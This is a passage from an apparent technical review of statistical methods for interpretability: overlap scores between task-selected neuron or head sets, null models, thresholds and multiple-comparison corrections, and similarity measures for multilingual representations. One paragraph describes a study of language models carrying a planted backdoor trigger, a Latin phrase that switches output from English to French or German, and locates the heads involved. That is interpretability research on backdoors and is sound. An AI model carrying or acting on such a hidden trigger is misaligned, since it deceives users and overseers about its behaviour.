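Because of superposition, a neuron might activate both for digits in an addition problem and for the names of metals in a science question. It adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases, but other neurons' outputs differ, so later layers can use that vector for different purposes. Attribution patching would still give the neuron a high score on both tasks.

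Even a large overlap between whole circuits is weak evidence of a common method. In Mondorf and colleagues' model, the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and shifting its symbols overlapped more than most, with Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and overlap coefficients of about 0.6. Yet these circuits did worse on one another's tasks than other circuits did. The untrained network is a more extreme case because its sets of neurons overlapped even though it had no method.

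### Different units with the same method

Two tasks can also have low overlap even though the network computes them the same way, because a network can learn the same function twice. It might have one group of neurons for adding numbers written as digits and another for adding numbers written as words. The Jaccard index would be 0 even if both groups followed the same steps. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in these two formats share neurons, so the models they studied probably do not keep the two entirely separate.

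Merullo and colleagues found a likely case of duplication in larger versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for the name task were also among the top ten for the colour task, but in GPT-2 XL the two top tens had no heads in common. Many of the important heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, and five of the top ten for the name task behaved the same way on the colour task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same result, so tasks with a common method are less likely to use exactly the same heads. Comparing only the top ten heads may also have missed some sharing.

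The measured overlap between features also depends on how many features the sparse autoencoder has, which the researcher chooses before training it. A larger autoencoder tends to replace one general feature with several specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might have a single feature for numbers that is active in both sums and dates, while a larger one might have one feature for numbers in sums and another for numbers in dates. Switching from the small autoencoder to the larger one would reduce the overlap on this concept between a task about sums and a task about dates from 1 to 0, although the network had not changed.

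Li and Subramani checked whether splitting affected how consistently features recur within a task. On three tasks in Gemma 2 2B, they switched from autoencoders with about 16,000 features per layer to ones with about 65,000. Features recurred across inputs about as often as before on two tasks and slightly less often on addition, so splitting had little effect within these tasks. Splitting could still affect the overlap between tasks, because inputs from different tasks are more likely than inputs from the same task to activate different pieces of a split feature.

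## Null models and selection thresholds for overlap scores

Two tasks' sets of units can overlap even when the tasks are unrelated. To interpret a Jaccard index of 3%, an experimenter has to know what index to expect without the kind of sharing in question. A null model is a rule for generating those expected scores. An index of 3% can be far above the expected score under one null model and close to it under another.

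### The overlap of random sets

The simplest null model draws each task's set at random. Suppose a network has N units and each set contains n of them. Each unit in the second set has a probability of n/N of also being in the first, so the expected number of shared units is n × n/N, or n²/N. The number of shared units follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the chance of holding a certain number of aces in a hand of cards:

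P(k shared) = C(n, k) × C(N − n, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

If each set is a fraction f of the units, then n = fN. The expected intersection is f²N and the expected union is 2fN − f²N, which gives:

expected Jaccard index ≈ f²N / (2fN − f²N) = f/(2 − f)

The sets that Han and colleagues compared each contain 0.1% of a model's neurons, so the expected index for two random sets of this size is 0.001/1.999, or 0.05%. The 3.0% overlap between tasks from different domains is about 60 times this, and the 12.9% overlap between tasks within a domain is about 260 times. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 1,769,472 MLP neurons, two random sets of 1,769 would share 1.8 neurons on average, whereas two tasks from different domains share about 90.

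These multiples depend on which neurons were eligible for the sets. Han and colleagues ranked only neurons with positive scores, but made each set 0.1% of all neurons. If a neuron's sign on one task is unrelated to its sign on another, this restriction leaves the expected overlap unchanged. If the same half of the neurons had positive scores on every task, both sets would come from a pool of N/2, the expected index would double to 0.1%, and the overlap between domains would be 30 times chance rather than 60. Either way, the supposedly separate domains share far more neurons than random sets would.

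### Why random sets are too easy to beat

Random selection gives every unit the same chance of being chosen, but no localization method does. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, so the top 10% of its units is 70 units. Two random sets of this size would share 7 units on average, for a Jaccard index of 7/133, or about 0.05.

Suppose that the localization method always selects all 28 MLP blocks and fills the other 42 places with random heads. The two sets share the 28 blocks and an average of 42²/672 = 2.6 heads, so their index is 30.6/109.4, or 0.28. The tasks had no influence on the choice of units, yet the number shared is about ten standard deviations above the average for random sets.

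Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks make up as much as 41% of the set of units selected for a task in Llama-3.2-3B, although they are only about 4% of the model's units. A tiny p-value for overlap against random sets may therefore mean only that the method tends to select certain units.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used random sets of heads as the null model in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They studied language models whose developers had planted a trigger during training, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French or German. They used activation patching to find the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing ordinary French or German text. The two lists shared three to six heads, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43. For random lists, the expected index is below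 0.01, and the probability of sharing five heads is less than one in a million.

This rules out coincidence, but the overlap could still come from heads that matter for every task. Comparing the trigger heads with the top ten heads for an unrelated task, such as the sentence about Mary and John, would test this. Ablation gave mixed support. For German, removing the shared heads did more damage than removing random heads, but for French it had no significant effect in the two larger models.

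### Matching the random sets to the real ones

A matched null model draws random sets that resemble the real ones in chosen respects. The experimenter divides the units into groups, such as heads and MLP blocks, and draws as many units from each group as the real set has there. If group i has Nᵢ units, of which task A's set contains aᵢ and task B's contains bᵢ, then:

expected number shared = a₁b₁/N₁ + a₂b₂/N₂ + …

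In the Llama example, this is 28 × 28/28 + 42 × 42/672 = 30.6, so matching by type accounts for all of the overlap.

The groups can also be layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for activations in BERT, a small language model, that distinguish AI-written from human text. They considered 9,216 activations, 768 from each of 12 layers, and call each one a neuron. Their method consistently selected 45 to 62 neurons for each of six AI text generators. The average Jaccard index between the generators' neuron sets was 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 expected from random sets.

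For the four generators trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of these neurons were in the last layer. Two sets of 51 neurons, each with 17 in that layer, would share an average of 17²/768 + 34²/8,448 = 0.51 neurons by chance, compared with 0.28 if the neurons were drawn at random from all layers. Matching by layer nearly doubles the expected index, to 0.005. The observed indices among these four generators ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, so the concentration in one layer explains very little of their overlap.

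A neuron's activity may matter much more than its location. Attribution scores grow with the change in activation, so neurons that activate often and strongly tend to score highly on any task. Suppose a network has 100,000 neurons, of which 1,000 are very active, and each task's set contains 80 of these and 20 others. Two random sets of 100 neurons would share 0.1 neurons on average, for a Jaccard index of 0.05%. Random sets with the same 80/20 split would share 80²/1,000 + 20²/99,000 = 6.4 on average, for an index of 3.3%.

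A small pool of very active neurons could produce the 3.0% overlap between Han and colleagues' domains. Random selection would give that figure if every task drew its neurons from the same 1.7% of the network. To test this explanation, an experimenter could group neurons by layer, by how often they are active on ordinary text and by the typical size of their activations. Replacing every selected neuron with a random one from its group, and repeating this thousands of times, would give the overlap expected by chance.

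Matching the random sets too closely to the real ones can hide real overlap. If each group contains a single neuron, the random sets are identical to the real ones and no overlap can exceed chance. A neuron may also be very active because many tasks use it, in which case matching on activity removes some of the real sharing. This is appropriate for testing whether two tasks have something in common beyond general machinery, but not for predicting collateral loss, because ablating general machinery harms other tasks too.

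One way to compare scores that have different chance levels is to rescale them:

corrected index = (J − J₀)/(1 − J₀)

J₀ is the expected index under the chosen null model. The corrected index is 0 at chance and 1 for identical sets. Under EAP-IG, the average index between tasks for heads and MLP blocks was 0.56. Correcting for chance lowers this to 0.54 if J₀ is 0.05, or to 0.39 if J₀ is 0.28.

### Which question a null model answers

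| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Random sets | Is there any overlap beyond coincidence? |
| Matched random sets | Is there more overlap than the type, layer and activity of the units would produce? |
| Sets for unrelated tasks | Do these two tasks share more than general machinery? |
| Shuffled domain labels | Does the overlap follow the proposed grouping of tasks? |
| Control masks | Does it matter which units the method selected? |

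Comparison with unrelated tasks is the most direct check on how much overlap comes from general machinery, because the same localization method is used for all the tasks. If addition and subtraction have an index of 0.40, but addition averages 0.35 with several unrelated tasks, only a small part of the overlap is specific to arithmetic. The unrelated tasks should match the tasks of interest in prompt format and accuracy, or differences in these will also affect the comparison.

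Shuffling labels tests a whole grouping at once. Han and colleagues subtracted the average overlap across domains from the average overlap within them and got 9.9 percentage points. They then randomly reassigned the domain labels among the 46 tasks and recalculated the difference, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value was below 0.0001. Neurons that every task uses cannot explain this result, because they raise both averages equally, but anything else that varies by domain could, including similar answer words.

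The test needs a fair number of tasks. Four tasks can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. Six tasks can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, which lowers the minimum to 1/10.

A control mask is a set of units that should not be relevant to the capability. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) used such masks to study Yami, an endangered Austronesian language of Taiwan. In nine models, they selected up to 1% of the MLP neurons as specific to particular languages. The Yami set had an average Jaccard index of 0.152 with the set for Filipino, a related language, and 0.000 with a control set for Russian, Vietnamese and Korean. Random sets would have an index of at most about 0.005.

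The contrast is less impressive than it looks because Hsieh and Lian selected the Yami neurons for responding to Yami rather than to a comparison group that included all three control languages. This selection rule made overlap with the control set less likely. An unrelated set is a fair baseline for overlap only if the selection rule does not exclude its units in advance.

Hsieh and Lian also tested whether the choice of neurons mattered. They trained each model to translate between Yami and Chinese, updating only the selected Yami neurons within the MLP blocks, and compared this with updating the same number of random neurons. Training the Yami neurons scored 0.29 points higher (interval −0.82 to 1.24) on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their similarity to a reference. A set of neurons can therefore overlap with a related set about 30 times more than chance without any demonstrated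 advantage over random neurons. However, every version of the training also changed the attention layers, which may account for most of what the models learned.

### When a task's own set is unstable

Low overlap between two tasks may only mean that the localization method selects different units each time, even for the same task. To check this, an experimenter can randomly split a task's questions into two halves, select units from each half and compare the two sets. This split-half overlap is a practical upper limit, since two tasks are unlikely to overlap more than each overlaps with itself. If two halves of the addition questions have an overlap index of 0.10, an index of 0.08 between addition and translation is no evidence that the tasks are separate.

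Blicharz and Grunwald's sets are much more stable than that. When they repeated the selection on different samples of text from the same generator, the average index was between 0.67 and 0.76, compared with 0.073 between generators. Instability therefore explains little of the difference between generators. These ceilings are probably somewhat too high, because any two samples shared roughly three-quarters or more of their texts. Blicharz and Grunwald had also chosen the sample size and the strictness of the selection partly to make the sets stable.

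Psychologists have long adjusted for unstable measurements with Spearman's correction for attenuation, which divides an observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two measures' reliabilities. A version for sets of equal size uses the number of shared units:

corrected overlap = shared(A, B) / √(shared(A₁, A₂) × shared(B₁, B₂))

A₁ and A₂ are the sets from the two halves of task A's questions, and B₁ and B₂ are the corresponding sets for task B. Shared(A, B) should also come from half-sized samples, because sets based on all the questions are more stable.

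Suppose every set has 1,000 units. The sets from the two halves of A share 400 units, those from the two halves of B share 225, and A and B share 60. The Jaccard index between the tasks is 60/1,940, or 0.03, but the corrected overlap is 60/√(400 × 225) = 60/300 = 0.20. The tasks are still mostly separate, but they overlap much more than the raw index indicates.

Let pᵢ be the probability that unit i enters A's set when the experimenter picks a random half of the questions, and let qᵢ be the same probability for B. If the halves are independent, the three expected counts are the sums of pᵢqᵢ, pᵢ² and qᵢ² over all units. With counts, the formula therefore estimates the cosine similarity between the two lists of probabilities, which is 1 if the lists are the same and 0 if no unit can enter both sets. Using Jaccard indices instead gives 0.17 in this example, because the index is not proportional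 to the number of shared units.

Differences in reliability can also change which of two scores is higher. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) measured how closely language models' representations of captions match a vision model's representations of the images or video clips. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights scored higher than all three 7-billion-weight models. One reason was that it represented different captions of the same clip more consistently, with a reliability of 0.577 compared with 0.350 for Pythia-6.9B. After correction for reliability on the video clips, Pythia-6.9B scored higher, at 0.546 compared with 0.516. Overlap scores could similarly make tasks with noisy attribution scores look more separate than tasks with stable ones.

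The correction fails when the two halves of a task's questions yield few of the same units. If the halves share 4 units for one task and 9 for the other, the divisor is only 6, so a single extra unit shared between the tasks raises the corrected overlap by 0.17. The result can even exceed 1. Splitting the questions also cannot reveal errors that the localization method makes on both halves.

### How the score changes with the selection threshold

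The selection threshold sets how many top-scoring units count as belonging to a task. Suppose two tasks use exactly the same 200 neurons out of 1.8 million, and the threshold selects 2,000 for each task. The other 1,800 neurons in each set scored high by chance, so the Jaccard index is about 200/3,800, or 0.05. Now suppose both tasks use the same 20,000 neurons, and noise determines which 2,000 of them score highest for each task. The two sets share 2,000²/20,000 = 200 neurons on average, and the index is again about 0.05.

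A threshold that is too loose or too strict can therefore make identical tasks look separate. In both cases, the split-half index would also be about 0.05, so the experimenter could tell that the low overlap between tasks is not evidence that they are separate.

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison at four thresholds. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points, from ablating neurons selected for another task in the same domain or in a different one:

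| Neurons selected | Expected from random sets | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains at the strictest threshold, which suggests a strong division, but only 1.4 times at the loosest. The difference is statistically significant at every threshold, so a p-value alone would not show how much the ratio changes.

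Some decline is inevitable because any two sets become more alike as they grow towards the whole network, but chance overlap accounts for little of it here. Subtracting the expected index from both values at 5% leaves 11.5% and 7.6%, a ratio of 1.5. Han and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring neurons are the most specific to a domain and that lower-ranked neurons serve more domains. Very active neurons could also contribute to this pattern.

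In the ablation results, removing another domain's neurons lowers a domain's score by 2.0 points at the 0.1% threshold and by 16.6 points at 5%. A developer who plans to ablate 5% of the neurons would therefore badly underestimate the collateral loss if they relied on the overlap at 0.1%.

Requiring units to recur across inputs adds a second threshold. When Li and Subramani raised this threshold from 50% to 85% of inputs, the task's set still covered an average of 60.8% of the heads and MLP blocks selected for a single input under EAP-IG, but almost none of the neurons. At 100%, the sets of neurons were nearly empty. Sets that small tend to have no units in common whatever the tasks are, and the index is undefined if both are empty.

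The safest course is to report the whole curve, with the expected overlap and the split-half overlap at each threshold. If researchers pick the threshold with the largest difference between groups, the p-value will be too low unless they also choose the threshold this way in every shuffle of the labels.

### Testing many pairs of tasks

Forty-six tasks form 1,035 pairs. If a researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, about 52 will look significant even with no real sharing. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00005. A test based on R random draws cannot give a p-value below 1/(R + 1), so reaching that level takes more than 20,000 draws.

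The pairs of tasks are not independent, because each task belongs to 45 of them. If the set for addition contains unusually many very active neurons, all 45 of its scores may rise together. Treating the 1,035 scores as independent therefore exaggerates the evidence. Han and colleagues avoid this by shuffling task labels rather than pair labels.

Some of the tasks are close variants of one another, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. Shuffling tasks individually can put these variants in different groups, where their high overlap counts as overlap across domains. A stricter test would shuffle whole families of tasks, keeping the variants together.

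To find which individual pairs stand out, a researcher can draw one random set for every task, calculate all 1,035 indices and record only the highest. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of maxima. A real pair is significant after correcting for all the comparisons if its index exceeds 95% of these maxima. Each round uses the same random set for a task in all of its pairs, so this method also accounts for the dependence between pairs. The random sets should still match the real ones in type, layer and activity.

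For a small number of tests, Holm's correction is less severe than Bonferroni's. It multiplies the lowest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, without letting any corrected value fall below the one before. Han and colleagues' p-values for overlap were below 0.0001 for formal reasoning, 0.0048 for language, 0.0050 for physical reasoning and 0.0165 for social reasoning. After Holm's correction, they are <0.0004, 0.0144, 0.0144 and 0.0165, so all four remain significant at the 5% level. Bonferroni's correction would raise the value for social reasoning to 0.066, which is above that level.

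With too few models or too many comparisons, a test cannot produce a significant result, whatever the data. Hsieh and Lian tested each difference by reversing its sign in every possible combination of their nine models, 2⁹ = 512 in all. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/512, or 0.0039. With 16 comparisons, Holm's correction raises this to 0.0625, so even a difference that had the same sign in all nine models could not be significant at the 5% level. They relied on effect sizes and intervals instead. Researchers can calculate this minimum before running an experiment and add models or drop comparisons if it is too high.

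### What to report with an overlap score

- The number of units of each type in the network, the size of each set, and any rule that excluded units before ranking
- The number of shared units as well as the Jaccard index
- The overlap expected from random sets, both unmatched and matched by type, layer and activity
- The overlap with several unrelated tasks under the same localization method
- The split-half overlap of each task, from halves with no questions in common
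- All of these scores at several thresholds
- The number of comparisons, the method of correction, and the lowest p-value that the design allows

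## Similarity of representations across languages

A model that answers a question in both English and French might use the same internal computation for both or a separate one for each. Most research on this compares the model's activations directly, without first selecting units for each language. If a sentence and its translation produce nearly the same activations, later layers could process both in the same way.

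### Comparing activations on parallel text

The experimenter runs parallel text, the same content written in two or more languages, through the model and stores the activations after every layer. A common source is FLORES-200, whose test set has 1,012 sentences translated into many languages. The experimenter compares the languages' activations at each layer because similarity usually rises towards the middle of the network and falls near the output, where the model has to produce words in a particular language.

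A sentence and its translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so their activations can't be matched token by token. The usual solution is mean pooling, which averages a sentence's activation vectors into one. Mean-pooled cosine is the cosine of the angle between two such averages, ā and b̄:

cosine = (ā · b̄) / (‖ā‖ × ‖b̄‖)

The cosine similarity between two sentences' averaged token vectors is 1 if the averages point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It ignores the lengths of the averaged vectors and all variation between the tokens within a sentence. A cosine of 0.97 between translations means little if unrelated sentences score 0.95. The cosine gap corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine over all pairings of sentences, which would leave 0.02 here.

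### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Let X be a matrix with one row per English sentence and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the French translations. After subtracting each column's mean:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

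Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA in effect tabulates how similar the model's representations of the English sentences are to each other, does the same for French, and compares the two tables. It is close to 1 if sentences with similar representations in English have translations with similar representations in French.

Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying the whole set by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single direction changes it, so CKA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they prove that a measure with that invariance cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

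Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two separate networks, whose axes need not match. Within one network, rotation matters because later layers read from fixed directions. If the French activations were a copy of the English ones rotated into entirely different dimensions, CKA would be 1, but weights that read the English directions would get no signal from the French activations. *DEPART* (2026) nevertheless requires measures for comparing languages to be invariant to rotation, and rejects cosine similarity because it is not.

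### Neurons, clusters and neighbours

Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which Del and Fishel introduced in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022), keeps the network's own axes. Here a "neuron" is one dimension of the activation vector. For each dimension, the experimenter correlates its values on the English sentences with its values on the translations, and then averages the absolute correlations over all d dimensions:

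ANC = (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_d|) / d

ANC ignores each dimension's mean and scale. Because it uses absolute values, it also counts a dimension as perfectly aligned if it rises in English whenever it falls in French, although later layers would treat those two signals as opposites.

The mixture-model dominance score, from Shani and Basirat (2025), measures how well the activations separate by language. The version used in later comparisons has four steps:

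1. Pool the token activations from all languages.
2. Keep only the directions of greatest variance, enough to cover 98% of the total.
3. Fit one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each language's tokens.
4. Count the share of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.

A high score is supposed to mean that the languages share a space. The score ignores everything in the discarded 2% of the variance.

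Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at nearest neighbours instead. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, define it as the harmonic mean of two numbers. The bridge score B is the share of a language's points that have at least a certain number of other languages among their nearest neighbours, typically three languages among five neighbours. Reachability R is the share of the other languages that appear near any point at all:

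ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

If 40% of French tokens pass the bridge test and every other language appears somewhere among the neighbours, B is 0.4, R is 1 and ILO is 0.57. A language counts as reached if it appears as a neighbour just once, which is easy with thousands of tokens per language, so most differences in ILO come from the bridge score. ILO doesn't check whether neighbours have the same meaning, so a comma surrounded by commas from other languages would raise the score.

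### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a network's activation vectors to point in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured it in 21 models by taking the cosine between random pairs of token activations. The average cosine in the middle of the network exceeded 0.85 in every model and reached 0.99 in some.

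The first token contributes to this problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mean pooling over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, because one token near the start dominated the average. The comparison was meaningful only when the first position was left out. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the vector at the token with the extreme activations is nearly the same regardless of the text.

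Anisotropy can involve a constant offset shared by all the vectors, a concentration of variance in a few directions, or both. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but not the concentration. The offset can distort cosine similarity, while the concentration can distort CKA and the dominance score.

### The effect of text length

A shared offset also makes mean-pooled cosine depend on the length of the text, as Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show. They model each token's activation as a fixed vector μ plus independent noise, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. Averaging over more tokens shrinks the noise but leaves μ intact, so the averages of long texts lie closer to μ and to one another. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

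expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖²

Suppose ‖μ‖ is 10, σ is 1 and d is 4,096, so ρ is 40.96. Two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each have an expected cosine of 1/1.41, or about 0.71. If one text has only 30 tokens, the expected cosine falls to 1/√(1.41 × 2.37), or about 0.55.

These values overstate how large the effect is in strongly anisotropic models. The noise in the example is about six times as long as μ, so two individual tokens would have a cosine of only 0.02. If tokens had a cosine of 0.95, as in many real models, the same two comparisons would give 0.9995 and 0.9989. In Mitra and Kumar's formula, the effect disappears both when there is no shared vector and when the shared vector is much longer than the noise, although they describe the effect as growing with anisotropy. Even a tiny effect can matter, though, because strong anisotropy also compresses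 the differences due to content into a narrow range.

Length did matter in real models. Mitra and Kumar compared representations of solutions to 164 programming problems, each solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, they measured how much closer the other languages' solutions were to the Python solution than to one another. In four code models, the ratio of the shorter text's length to the longer one's explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this measure across problems. Syntax depth and the share of tokens the programs had in common explained almost no additional variation.

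They then repeated the analysis in CodeLlama-7B with CKA. The three predictors together explained 13% of the variation instead of 72%, and the coefficient for length changed from +0.86 to −0.37. For natural language, they used Mistral-7B with 442 English–French and 428 English–German sentence pairs. Length explained 23% of the variation in cosine for the French pairs and 33% for the German pairs, but less than 1% of the variation in CKA for either.

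### Whether models "think in English"

Some researchers argue that multilingual models convert other languages into an English-like form in their middle layers. Mitra and Kumar accept that the representations of different languages converge but argue that English appears central only because of the metric. English text usually needs fewer tokens than its translations, which they say makes English look closer to the other languages than it is.

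By the paper's own formula, length alone should have the opposite effect and make English look like an outlier, because a shorter text has a noisier average. If a sentence takes 30 tokens in English and 60 in both French and German, the values from the example above give an expected cosine of 0.50 between English and either translation, but 0.59 between French and German. The experiments show that length must be controlled for, but they don't show that it created the apparent role of English.

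The artefact also does not affect evidence from other methods. Mitra and Kumar list Wendler and colleagues' 2024 study of Llama-2 among those that relied on mean-pooled cosine, but Holmström and colleagues describe it as using the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words. Researchers can check whether those words are English without averaging over tokens.

Two findings give reason to doubt that English is a universal intermediate language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two ways of estimating which language a model uses internally, one from its representations and one from decoded words. The two estimates often differed throughout the training of two models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a small model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese also developed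 features shared between languages in its middle layers. A shared space can therefore form without English, although a model trained mostly on English may still rely heavily on English.

### Which measures predict transfer

One test of a similarity measure is whether it predicts cross-lingual transfer. Holmström and colleagues trained each of their 21 models on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, logical inference between sentences, common-sense questions, topic classification and finding answers in a passage. The models came from five families and had 125 million to 14 billion weights.

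They then correlated each model's average accuracy in the other languages with its similarity scores. The last column shows whether the relationship held among models of the same family:

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Dominance score | 0.52 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
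| CKA | 0.14 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Most of ANC's high correlation and part of ILO's come from differences between model families, which also differ in training data and architecture. Without the OPT models, which saw very little text in other languages, the correlation fell to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC.

ILO can still rank individual models wrongly. XGLM-7.5B has a much lower ILO than the smaller XGLM-4.5B (0.24 versus 0.44), yet it transferred better on all five tasks. The study is also observational, so diverse training data could raise both ILO and transfer without either causing the other. Wilie and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They found that training a model on one language disrupted the alignment between languages. Freezing the early layers during training preserved both the alignment and more of the performance in other languages, but it also limits many other changes.

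Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, asked which language a developer should train a given model on to get good results in another. They ran 816 transfer experiments with 12 African languages, three models and three tasks. The average correlation with transfer was 0.41 for the cosine gap, 0.40 for the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was the correct translation, and 0.10 for CKA.

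On the task of finding names in text, the cosine gap's correlation with transfer was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each of the three models, but −0.18 when the researchers pooled them. AfriBERTa, which had the largest average gap, also had the worst transfer. A similarity score that is useful for choosing between languages in one model can therefore be misleading for choosing between models.

Other measures that check for correct translations also correlate well with transfer. *From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) represents each sentence by its MLP neuron activations and counts how often a sentence's translation is closer to it than any other sentence is. With only 100 sentence pairs, this score had a correlation of 0.85 with transfer. Unlike ILO, it doesn't count neighbours that merely come from different languages.

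### What the dominance score discards

The dominance score misjudged some models badly. The table gives four of Holmström and colleagues' models, with the number of directions needed to cover 98% of the variance at the layer where sharing was highest:

| Model | Dominance | ILO | CKA | Transfer | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
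| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |

XGLM-4.5B is no more multilingual than OPT by the dominance score, although its transfer is much closer to BLOOM's. Every model with a high score kept only two directions, the minimum the procedure allows. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) applies the same framework to dialects and also had to impose a minimum, because the method became unstable when very few directions remained.

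Holmström and colleagues checked what the method had discarded by training probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to identify the language of the text. At layers with high dominance scores, probes restricted to the discarded directions were 96% to 99% accurate, while those restricted to the retained directions did no better than guessing. The network still encoded the language but had moved this information to directions with little variance.

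This explains why Qwen3-8B scores 0.90. If ten languages have identical distributions in the retained plane, a token fits its own language best only one time in ten, so the expected score is 0.9. The score shows only that language information is missing from two of the network's thousands of directions.

### How a few directions can decide CKA

CKA keeps every direction but gives those with high variance far more weight. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for successively less of the variance:

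CKA = Σ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbⱼ²)

The variance along component i in the first language is aᵢ, and uᵢ is the vector of the sentences' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. For the second language, bⱼ and vⱼ are defined the same way. The numerator sums over every pair of components.

A single high-variance direction can largely determine CKA. Suppose the representations of each language have one component with a variance of 100 and 100 components with a variance of 1 each, so the large component accounts for half of the total variance. If the large component matches perfectly between the languages and the others are unrelated, CKA is 100²/(100² + 100 × 1²) = 0.99. If the large component is unrelated and the other 100 match perfectly, CKA is 0.01.

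This happens in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues studied image classifiers in which long runs of layers had very high CKA with one another. The similarity came from a small group of images that shared a feature, such as a blue background, and produced unusually large activations. Removing the 10% of images that most dominated the first component eliminated the pattern in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough.

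Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's poor performance to the direction that all the vectors share. They subtracted each column's mean before computing CKA, which rules out a constant offset as the cause. A dominant direction of variation could still explain it, but their scores ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73, which is not close to CKA's maximum of 1.

Sentence length is one possible explanation. If a sentence's average activation includes a first token with a huge, fixed activation, that token's contribution shrinks as the sentence gets longer, so the averages differ mainly by length. Long sentences tend to have long translations, so these averages would correlate across languages. If the correlation between two languages were 0.8, CKA would be about 0.8² = 0.64, regardless of how the model represented meaning. Recomputing CKA without the first token would test this.

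Unrelated representations can also score well above zero. For random vectors with equal variance in d dimensions, the expected CKA over n sentences is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions and 1,012 sentences, this is 0.80. In real activations, most of the variance lies in fewer directions, which lowers the expected CKA by an amount that differs between models.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows that training can raise CKA even when the data being compared are mismatched. He trained language models to arrange 627 sentences in the same way as brain scans of people reading them. In the smallest model, CKA with the scans rose from 0.10 to 0.34. When he shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the sentences, training still raised CKA to 0.31. Even without a model, a shuffled copy of the scan data scored 0.20 against the original.

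An experimenter can measure this baseline by shuffling the sentences in one language and recomputing the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used this kind of correction to test whether different models become more alike as they grow. Most of the evidence from global measures such as CKA disappeared, while agreement between nearest neighbours remained significant. This is consistent with neighbour-based scores working better between languages. Idris and colleagues used a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity and still found little relationship with transfer, so CKA must have other weaknesses too.

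### The dispute over CKA

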